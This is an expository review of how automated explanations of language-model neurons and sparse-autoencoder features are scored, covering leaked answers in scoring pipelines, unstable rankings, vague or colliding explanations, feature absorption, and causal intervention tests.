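A score can also be high because the test items reveal the answers. Chen looked for such clues in the public data behind several scoring pipelines. The largest set was Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens. Chen used 500 random features and 1,001 runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

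Each passage is 17 tokens long. The pipeline cuts active passages around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them, and that token is almost always marked. In inactive passages, the pipeline picks the tokens to mark with a random number generator that it resets to the same seed each time, so the marks repeatedly fall in the same places and almost never on the ninth token. Inactive passages also have more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active passages.

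It is therefore possible to answer the items without knowing what the feature is supposed to represent:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Say yes if the ninth token is marked | 0.979 |
| Use only the number of marks | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading the explanation | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading the explanation | 0.812 |

The language models averaged 0.838 over all the runs. Chen calls rules like the first two explanation-free because they use only how the pipeline built an item, not the explanation or the text.

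The 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, and Chen had to infer which version of the pipeline's code produced the runs. If the marks in inactive passages were instead placed at random, an average of 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the ninth token about a fifth of the time, and the rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on where they fall, so this doubt affects it much less.

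Other pipelines reveal the right answers in different ways. In the current version of delphi, every inactive passage has a mark at the 25th of its 32 tokens, while only 4.3 percent of active ones do. Labeling a passage active whenever that token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Chen also found that the explainer had already been shown 10 of the 50 active passages that delphi used to test each explanation. Rules based on marks can't work on SAEBench, which doesn't use them.

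### Differences between passages and within them

OpenAI's neuron data has a similar weakness because the released files list each neuron's five top-activating passages before the random ones. Chen tried a rule that predicts the same activation for every token in the first five passages and zero everywhere else. Across 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. The rule beat the simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons.

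GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much of a correlation can come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing where in those passages it is active.

A standard formula separates the two kinds of knowledge:

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within passages}} + \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between passages}}$$

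Here $\eta^2$ is the share of variance in the true activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length, is $r_b$. The correlation within passages, $r_w$, is calculated after subtracting the passage averages from the true and predicted activations.

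If a prediction is the same for every token in a passage, then $\hat\eta = 1$ and the within-passage part vanishes, so the score is $r_b\,\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$. In an invented example with ten passages of 64 tokens, a neuron is equally active on 8 tokens in each of five passages and inactive on all other tokens. Predicting "active" for every token in those five passages and "inactive" elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.26, even though the prediction is wrong for 280 of the 320 tokens it labels active.

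For the 400 neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288. A predictor given only each passage's true average would therefore score 0.288, well above GPT-4's simulator. Chen's averages for the simulator ($r_w$ = 0.143, $r_b$ = 0.270, $\hat\eta$ = 0.296) imply that roughly 0.13 of its score came from within passages and 0.02 from between them, so it had some skill at locating activations. Its total score can't show this, however, because a predictor with no such skill could score higher.

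### Whether the scorers use the shortcuts

A giveaway in the data matters less if language models ignore it. In the stored fuzzing runs for another 50 features, each scorer saw only 16 items on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the scorers seldom made the rule's mistake. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks worked well. This could mean that they used the count or that such features are easier, and Chen does not settle which.

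Chen's main test of whether the giveaways distort comparisons used 49 features and Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev predicted activations on Neuronpedia's stored passages and on 64-token passages cut from web text so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. Its average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on the web passages, with lower scores on the latter for 44 of the 49 features.

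However, the features kept much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. By a criterion Chen had set in advance, the test did not show that the giveaway changed the ranking, but with one scorer and 49 features, it couldn't rule out a partial change. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in their share of inactive passages, so the position of the peak may not explain the entire drop in the average.

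The natural passages also gave the clearest evidence that a scorer can use explanations. Chen compared the predictions with several alternatives, including predictions made after shuffling the explanations so that each feature got one written for another feature.

| Prediction on natural passages | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, correct explanation | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct explanation | 0.194 |
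| Best single position for each feature, chosen using its true activations | 0.171 |
| True average of each passage | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |

Both models do far better with the correct explanation than with a shuffled one. Jev scores 0.331, of which 0.285 comes from within passages, so its success comes mostly from picking out the right tokens. Llama's score is statistically indistinguishable from the score obtained by using the best position for each feature, but no real scorer could use that rule, because choosing the positions requires knowing the answers.

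Training a scorer on passages with giveaways makes the problem worse. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored passages to predict where features are active. It scored 0.526 on new features when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. On natural passages, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

The work is a single-author preprint, and only one SAE had enough stored runs for a large test. The check on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, covered 12 features. The ninth-token rule had no equivalent in that check because the passages were longer and the peak could be anywhere. Counting marks still gave 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models.

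### High scores from untrained networks

Even an accurate explanation may not reveal anything that the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Paulo and colleagues had earlier randomised the SAE instead, leaving the language model intact, and found that it scored near chance.

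The experiments used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, randomised in three ways. The first version was the model before any training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and the third did the same but kept the vectors that represent individual tokens. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing.

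The scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. For the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves plotting the scorer's true positives against its false positives overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their scores.

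One version did score near chance. Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so that "papers" in one sentence had nothing in common with "papers" in another. This suggests why the randomised models did well. They still start with the same vector each time a word appears, and random weights don't destroy that regularity. If a vector is a combination of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

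$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse $z$ is the same, and an SAE can still find it.

Most features of the random models were simple and responded to a single word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature's strongest activations were all on the word "papers", and its explanation was about that word and the documents it refers to. This is a reasonable description of the feature, but it does not show that the model had learned anything about documents.

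Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained model from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained model, this spread increased from early to late layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a high score. In the random models, features that responded to many tokens tended to have low scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores often fail to show the difference between SAEs on trained models and SAEs on random ones, not that the SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

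The giveaways that Chen found are unlikely to explain this result, even though the fuzzing scores came from a version of delphi. Features from the model with fresh random vectors went through the same pipeline and scored near chance. Detection, which uses no marks, gave similar results.

### Scores that ignore missing or extra cases

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which scores change at all when an explanation gets worse. It puts 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework with 18 metrics and proposes two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test checks whether a score falls when an explanation loses some of the cases it should cover, and the Extra Labels Test checks whether the score falls when the explanation gains cases it should not cover.

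Many common ways of scoring explanations failed, including measuring recall alone, mixing top-activating and random passages, and using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random active case gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one. Another that failed was the difference between a unit's average activation on cases that fit the explanation and on cases that don't.

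Suppose that a unit has an activation of 1 on 100 of 100,000 tokens and 0 on the rest, and that an explanation covers exactly those 100 tokens. We could then change the explanation to cover only half of them, or to also cover 100 tokens on which the unit is inactive.

| Score | Exact | Half of the cases missing | 100 wrong cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
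| Difference in average activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens. If an explanation predicts all 100 but also 100 inactive ones, half of its predictions are wrong. AUC hardly changes, because the false positives are a tiny share of the 99,900 inactive tokens. The same applies to detection, because AUC equals balanced accuracy for yes-or-no predictions. The difference in average activation between the tokens an explanation selects and the rest instead hardly changes when the explanation misses 50 active tokens, because they barely raise the average of the almost 100,000 tokens it doesn't select.

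Correlation responds to both changes here because the example includes every token. When computed only on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, it can stop responding to extra cases, as in the example of "2000" and "2001".

### Another draw, another ranking

Researchers also use these scores to compare SAE designs or to choose which features to study. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are stable enough for these uses. They worked with SAEs on Pythia 160M and on Apertus 8B, a newer open model, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They varied one factor at a time: the body of text, the random draw of active passages, the explainer or the wording of the explanation. The scorer was always Gemini Flash.

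They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance that comes from lasting differences between features, and the denominator adds the variance in a single feature's score from one run to the next. At 1, every feature keeps its score. At 0, the score says nothing lasting about the feature. (Estimates from a sample can come out slightly negative.) The authors treat values below 0.5 as poor. For Pythia 160M they found:

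| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Changing the explainer or rewording the explanation made little difference to detection scores. Drawing different passages from the same text made a large difference to all three scores. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as they would by chance. The choice of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7 percent.

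Averages hid most of the changes in individual features' scores. The mean detection score on Pythia 160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, from general web pages to computer code. Some features may reasonably score differently on code and on web pages, but the top features also failed to match between the Pile and C4, another general collection of web text. Comparing the explanations didn't reveal the problem either, because they stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed.

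The differences between SAE designs were small and inconsistent. On Pythia 160M, the largest was 0.44 standard deviations, between two designs scored by simulation, but fuzzing scores for the same two designs differed by 0.01. A paper that compares designs on one sample of passages could easily report a difference of this size that another sample would reverse.

These results are hard to reconcile with Chen's, in which features kept much the same order on two quite different sets of passages. Chen kept each feature's explanation fixed, while van der Ben and colleagues generated new explanations for each draw, which may explain some of the difference. The studies also used different SAEs and scorers. Van der Ben and colleagues looked at one layer per model, never varied the scorer, and describe their shares of variance as approximate. A single draw isn't enough to tell whether an individual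 feature's score is noise, but these results don't justify concluding that such scores always are.

### What to compare a score with

A score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, since a rule that ignores the explanation gets 0.98 on one set of items and 0.5 on another. The right comparison depends on what the score is supposed to support:

| Conclusion | Compare the score with |
|---|---|
| The scorer uses the explanation | The same scorer on the same items with another unit's explanation |
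| The items can't be answered without it | The best explanation-free rule on the same items |
| The explanation is accurate | Separate results for new text that fits it and for text sampled wherever the unit is active |
| It describes this unit better than similar ones | Results on text that activates a similar unit but not this one |
| The network learned the pattern | Scores from the same pipeline on a randomised network |
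| One unit or SAE is easier to explain than another | The variation across new draws of passages |

Chen asks for comparisons with both a shuffled explanation and the best rule that uses no explanation, and neither can replace the other. Suppose a scorer outputs yes when the ninth token is marked and the passage roughly fits the explanation. A shuffled explanation would reduce its score to chance, because the passages would no longer fit. But even a vague explanation would score well if it had the right topic, because the scorer could use the mark to decide the cases that the explanation leaves open.

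van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation with new draws and being cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. Repeating the draw is also the cheapest of the variations they tested.

McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that if two features are active on the same test passages and have the same explanation, detection must give them the same score, so it can't show whether the explanation distinguishes them. McCann proposes finding the eight features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature being explained, and giving the scorer pairs of passages that activate one feature but not the other. McCann estimates that using four pairs for each of the eight features would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score.

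## What short explanations leave out

Better tests would catch many wrong explanations, but an explanation of only a few words still has to leave things out. It may be too vague to test, or fit dozens of other units equally well. It may also describe only the unit's strongest activations, or miss exceptions that follow no rule.

### "Related to" and "specifically"

More than 30 percent of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL's neurons contain the words "related to", according to Huang and colleagues. The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean words that begin with those two letters, or words with any English negative prefix, including "un-" and "non-". A neuron might match one reading and not the other.

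Other explanations name a broad category and then a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues point out that this wording leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active at a question mark. The choice of reading can greatly change an explanation's measured precision. GPT-4 explained another neuron as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". Suppose a text contains 1,000 place names, 10 of them related to Shanghai, and the neuron is active only on those 10. The explanation then has a precision of 100 percent on the narrow reading and 1 percent on the broad one. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is even harder to test, because "mostly" describes a proportion and no single year can contradict it.

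A scorer has only the phrase and can't ask what it means, as a person could in conversation. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test set, so their error rates cover only cases that were clear enough to judge.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a method for diagnosing poor explanations, provides a rough measure of how often it is unclear whether a passage fits an explanation. It used GPT-4o to rate how well passages of ordinary text fitted Neuronpedia's explanations of SAE features. GPT-4o rated 19,716 passages as a clear fit, 24,766 as a partial fit and 243,233 as no fit, so borderline cases outnumbered clear fits. GPT-4o mini, given the same task, agreed with 93 percent of the "no fit" ratings and 79 percent of the "clear fit" ratings, but only 45 percent of the "partial fit" ratings. Some of the disagreement must come from the smaller model's mistakes. FADE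 discards the partial fits before computing its scores, which is reasonable for grading an explanation. But a module that replaces a unit can't skip them, because it has to output a number at every token.

### One phrase for 101 features

Even a clear and correct explanation may fit many units. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measured it on 722 SAE features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. People, rather than an explainer model, had labelled these features for an earlier study. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was given to 101 features at 18 locations in the two models.

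McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. If $n_c$ features share label $c$, then someone who knows the label still lacks, on average,

$$H = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\log_2 n_c$$

bits. For the 722 features, the total is 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 of these and leave 2.85, which is like having to choose among about seven features after reading the label. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits, about a third of what is missing.

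McCann also reports that the average label covers 3.07 features. That figure understates collisions, because most labels are rare but most features have common ones. The average feature has a label that covers more than 20 features, even if we count only the 15 most common labels.

The annotators often knew more than they recorded in the labels, which averaged three words. In their notes on the "plural nouns" features, they mentioned algebra, scientific writing and multiple languages, and they sometimes wrote that a feature predicts "are" or "were". For 39 of the 70 features with notes, the notes included qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

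These figures probably overstate how often features collide in general. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural words, and McCann acknowledges that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual area. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 also appear in more than one layer, so a reader who knows the layer could tell some of those features apart. McCann expects collisions to be at least as common among explanations written by language models, but hasn't measured this. Language models often write longer explanations than people do, which should make exact matches rarer, but differently worded explanations can still predict the same activations. The work is a single-author preprint, and its counts for the two models (470 and 277) don't add up to 722, even after removing the one duplicate McCann mentions.

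When explanations replace the units in a layer, two features with the same explanation get the same prediction at every token, so wherever their activations differ, the prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

### Weak activations and other meanings

Top-activating examples misled researchers before language models started writing explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that a neuron in the language model BERT can appear to represent one simple concept when it represents something more complicated. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues cite this work when they caution that concepts found from the strongest examples depend on the body of text used and may describe a unit incompletely.

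PRISM is designed to find several patterns for each unit. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent by average activation, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and groups the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating passages. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

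PRISM always makes five clusters, so five descriptions don't prove that a neuron has five meanings. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the descriptions are. For one unit, nearly all of them mentioned units of time, and a human annotator who labelled the same clusters also mostly wrote about time. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions were often about as different as descriptions picked at random. This could mean that the neurons have many meanings or that the descriptions are poor.

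To test a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score is an AUC, here the chance that the unit's average activation is higher on one of these texts than on a random text. For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the averages were:

| Description | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's single explanation from 2023 | 0.64 |
| PRISM, average of the five | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of the five | 0.85 |
| Other neurons' descriptions, average of five | 0.52 |
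| Other neurons' descriptions, best of five | 0.65 |

A typical PRISM description is therefore no better than GPT-4's single one. Kopf and colleagues emphasise the 0.85, but picking the best of five descriptions raises the score even when they belong to other neurons, so it is fairer to compare 0.85 with 0.65. The gap suggests that at least one of the five usually captures something the neuron responds to. The test doesn't show whether the five together cover most of the neuron's activity, because it doesn't check for active cases that all of them miss.

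PRISM also still relies on strong activations. When Kopf and colleagues instead used passages from the lowest quarter of activations, the average AUC fell to 0.53, about the same as for other neurons' descriptions. This drop is little evidence about whether weak activations are meaningful, because passages in the lowest quarter activate the neuron less than most random text does. Even a perfect description of them should therefore score below 0.5.

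A test that uses no explanations gives better evidence. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same feature. Four came from one decile of activation strength, and Llama had to pick the fifth, which came from another. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. When the odd passage came from the weakest decile and the other four from the strongest, Llama picked it 51 percent of the time. With a strong passage among four weak ones, its accuracy fell as low as 13 percent.

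If most features had one meaning and were simply on or off, the two results would both be near 20 percent. If features measured the degree of something, both should be above 20 percent and about equal. The actual results could mean that strongly activating passages closely resemble one another while weakly activating ones vary, so a strong passage doesn't stand out among the weak ones. An explanation written from strong passages would then describe the most uniform part of the feature's range.

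### Exceptions that follow no rule

SAEs sometimes divide what looks like one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits are sensible, such as one feature for plural nouns in algebra and another for plural nouns elsewhere, but others are arbitrary. Chanin and colleagues identified a pattern they called feature absorption. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead.

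The effect is easiest to see with first letters, to which Chanin and colleagues allude in their title, *A Is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose that an SAE has a feature for words beginning with S, with direction $d_S$, and that the vector for the word "short" is made up of $d_S$ and a direction specific to that word, $d_{\text{short}}$. The SAE can rebuild the vector in two ways:

$$x \approx a\,d_S + b\,d_{\text{short}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \approx 1 \cdot d', \quad \text{where } d' = a\,d_S + b\,d_{\text{short}}$$

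Both solutions give identical results, but the first needs two active features and the second needs only one. An SAE with a fixed number of active features can use the spare feature to reduce its error elsewhere, and an SAE that is penalised for large activations incurs a smaller penalty. Training therefore favours the second solution if the encoder can learn to switch off the S feature at "short". The S feature is then active on "sun", "simple" and "seven" but not on "short".

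The explanation "words that begin with S" is now nearly right, but an exact one would have to list the exceptions. No natural phrase covers the list, because the words on it have nothing else in common except that each got its own feature during training. Another SAE trained on the same model could have different exceptions. Even a few exceptions may matter, since frequent words seem more likely than rare ones to get their own features.

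Kim and colleagues report a real case of this kind in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", including "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active on "state". Each explanation was accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two features' passages. Ordinary detection tests would probably miss it too, as they miss other rare errors.

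The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study reported this kind of arbitrary split in 57, 18 and 42 of the SAE's 16,384 features, less than 0.4 percent in each case. These are likely undercounts, because by default the study's tool shows experts only pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. If $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, then the similarity between $d_S$ and $d'$ is 0.37, so the tool would not show the pair.

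In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that splitting and absorption make it unsafe to treat an inactive feature as a sign that the information is missing. In the example, the vector for "short" still contains $d_S$, but the SAE represents it through the other feature. A module that followed the explanation "words that begin with S" would also switch on the S feature at "short", adding $d_S$ twice.

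### Whether the unit or the explanation is at fault

A poor score could mean that the explainer missed a clear pattern or that the unit has no clear pattern. FADE tries to tell these apart with several measures. For *clarity*, a language model writes text that fits the explanation, and the score shows how reliably the unit is more active on this text than on random passages. *Responsiveness* makes a similar comparison between real passages that fit the explanation and real passages that don't. Both scores equal |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Purity* is the average precision when real passages are ranked by activation, and it falls when unrelated passages also activate the unit strongly. (A fourth measure concerns the unit's effect on what the model writes.)

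One feature in Puri and colleagues' study was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because new text about belts doesn't usually contain the idiom. The feature had a clear pattern that the explanation only partly described. Another feature's explanation captured its main concept, but purity was low because the feature was also strongly active on unrelated text, so much of the problem lay with the feature itself.

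Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 random units at a time from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and to SAEs of two sizes:

| Units | Source of explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
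| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The smaller SAE's features were purer than neurons but had lower clarity. Puri and colleagues traced the lower clarity partly to features like the "belt" one, whose explanations were close to the right concept but not exact enough to produce text that activated them. The larger SAE did worse on all three measures, and they suspect it divides concepts so finely that explainers can't express the differences.

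This seems to conflict with the detection scores for Gemma 2 9B, which rose slightly with SAE size. The models are different, but the conflict may also come from the tests, since being too broad lowers an explanation's clarity score but seldom its detection score.

Kopf and colleagues likewise found neurons easier to describe than SAE features, though their test may be unfair to sparse features. The AUC formula in their paper counts a tie as a failure, and a feature that is inactive on both texts being compared produces a tie. This could be why PRISM descriptions of Gemma 2's SAE features averaged 0.43, below the 0.5 that guessing would give without ties.

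FADE's results also show how much the explanation alone can matter. For the same SAE, clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 when Puri and colleagues replaced Neuronpedia's explanations with their own, though theirs had an advantage because they had tuned their prompt using FADE. Giving the explainer more active passages, adding worked examples to its prompt or switching to GPT-4o brought clarity to about 0.6 at most.

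Kim and colleagues' experts came closer to blaming the units. They used the DECODE system to sort the features of the Gemma 2 9B SAE into five categories. For each feature, they saw passages from four ranges of activation strength and explanations from three language models.

| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The explanations capture the shared pattern | 51% | 46% | 45% |
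| Noisy Activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed Syntax | The explanations omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word part | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Missed Context | The explanations omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On these figures, 84 to 90 percent of the failures came from the SAE rather than the explainers. The exact shares deserve little trust, because each expert assigned only 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set that one of them had made with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and which leans towards difficult features. The F1 score, averaged over the five categories, was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the experts' own labels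 but between 0.23 and 0.29 for the classifier's. In the hand labels alone, noise is still the more common diagnosis, but by a smaller margin of about three to one. The experts chose Noisy Activation 61 times and the two categories for explainer errors 20 times.

"Noisy" can also cover different kinds of features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with more than one meaning may need their own category, and several phrases might describe some of them. Experts can also overlook patterns. One expert read the explanation "missing" for feature 10361, found few matching passages and marked the explanation as needing revision. After looking more closely, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the feature was well explained.

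Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they test explanations. Kim and colleagues' experts mainly checked whether an explanation fitted the active passages, which a broad explanation can easily do. The experts could also see detection and fuzzing scores but gave them little weight. A feature could therefore count as well explained in DECODE and still have low clarity in FADE.

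Paulo and Belrose avoid the problem by testing features without explanations. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words. In their main test, a person sees four passages that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. The active tokens are marked in the four activating passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder.

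The two researchers did this themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 64 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time on the most strongly activating passages. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, so if they were always right when they saw the pattern and guessed when they didn't, they saw it in (0.64 − 0.2)/0.8, or 55 percent, of cases. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent, close to chance, on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83, although it was usually less accurate.

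The human scores also correlated with fuzzing scores (0.77) and detection scores (0.48). Features with recognisable patterns therefore tend to have explanations that score well, so an explanation's score partly measures the unit itself. For features near 20 percent, a better explainer working from the same kind of passages probably wouldn't help much.

A high score is harder to interpret, because the random marks in the intruder may look out of place even to someone who hasn't recognised the feature's pattern. The intruders are also unrelated passages rather than near misses, so the test doesn't show exactly where a feature stops being active. A person could find every intruder for the "sta" feature and still expect it to be active on "state".

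## Whether explained units have the effects their explanations suggest

Explainers usually receive only passages that activate a unit, so their explanations describe its input. When active, the unit also adds a direction to the residual stream, and the effect of this output may concern a different subject from the input. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two subjects, but someone who had read only the activating passages would not expect the effect.

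A unit can also carry information that the model never uses. If a neuron's activation rises with the year mentioned in a text, a researcher can estimate the year from the activation, but later layers may get the year from somewhere else. Researchers therefore distinguish information a model encodes from information it uses. To show that the model uses the information, they have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

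### Copying an activation between two prompts

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL, whose neurons GPT-4 had explained. They needed tasks that the model always gets right and whose answers depend on the concept in the explanation. One of their examples is the prompt "The year after Y is", for a neuron explained as "years". The test has four steps:

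1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" (the source prompt) and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is" (the base prompt), which it completes with 2024.
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded one and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Check whether the answer is now 2001.

This procedure is an interchange intervention. If the model takes the year from this neuron, it should now answer as if it had read 2000. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a form that the model uses for this task. For a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, the requirement is

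$$\text{answer}\big(b \text{ with } a \leftarrow a(s)\big) = \text{answer}(s)$$

where $a(s)$ is the neuron's activation on the source prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of prompt pairs that meet this requirement. Researchers can also copy many neurons at once.

Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of several concepts that together cover 27 percent of GPT-4's explanations. They made at least 30 versions of each prompt, each with a different word or number, and paired versions at random to get 256 pairs. They copied activations at the word or number itself in the first 24 layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

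| Concept | Share of explanations | Example task, with the expected answer in bold |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (**3.2** |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also **played** |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is **Ottawa** |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is **Thursday** |

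### Explanations did little better than chance

The researchers ranked neurons in three ways and copied the top 1 percent, the top 6 percent and so on up to all of them. One ranking was random, another used GPT-4's explanations, and the third used correlation, favouring neurons that were strongly active on the relevant words in the test prompts and weakly active on others.

On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as editing random neurons. Editing neurons explained as numerical changed it more often than editing random ones, but far less often than editing neurons chosen by correlation.

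Copying a whole layer did change the model's answers, especially in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, the researchers had to copy several consecutive layers to see an effect. The top 20 percent of first-layer neurons by correlation accounted for 80 percent of that layer's effect, but 20 percent of a GPT-2 XL layer is 1,280 neurons. They found no single neuron that could change the model's behaviour by itself on any of the tasks.

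These results are weaker evidence against describing inputs than they first appear. Selecting neurons by correlation also relies on when they are active, and it found neurons with large effects. This method had the advantage of using the test prompts' own words, but its success suggests that GPT-4's explanations failed largely because they described inputs inaccurately. Huang and colleagues were also unsurprised by the result, since the explanations had so often been wrong about activations.

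The explanations also had little chance of success on the rarer concepts. Only 0.3 percent of explanations concern time expressions, so on average most of the top 1 percent of neurons would have other explanations.

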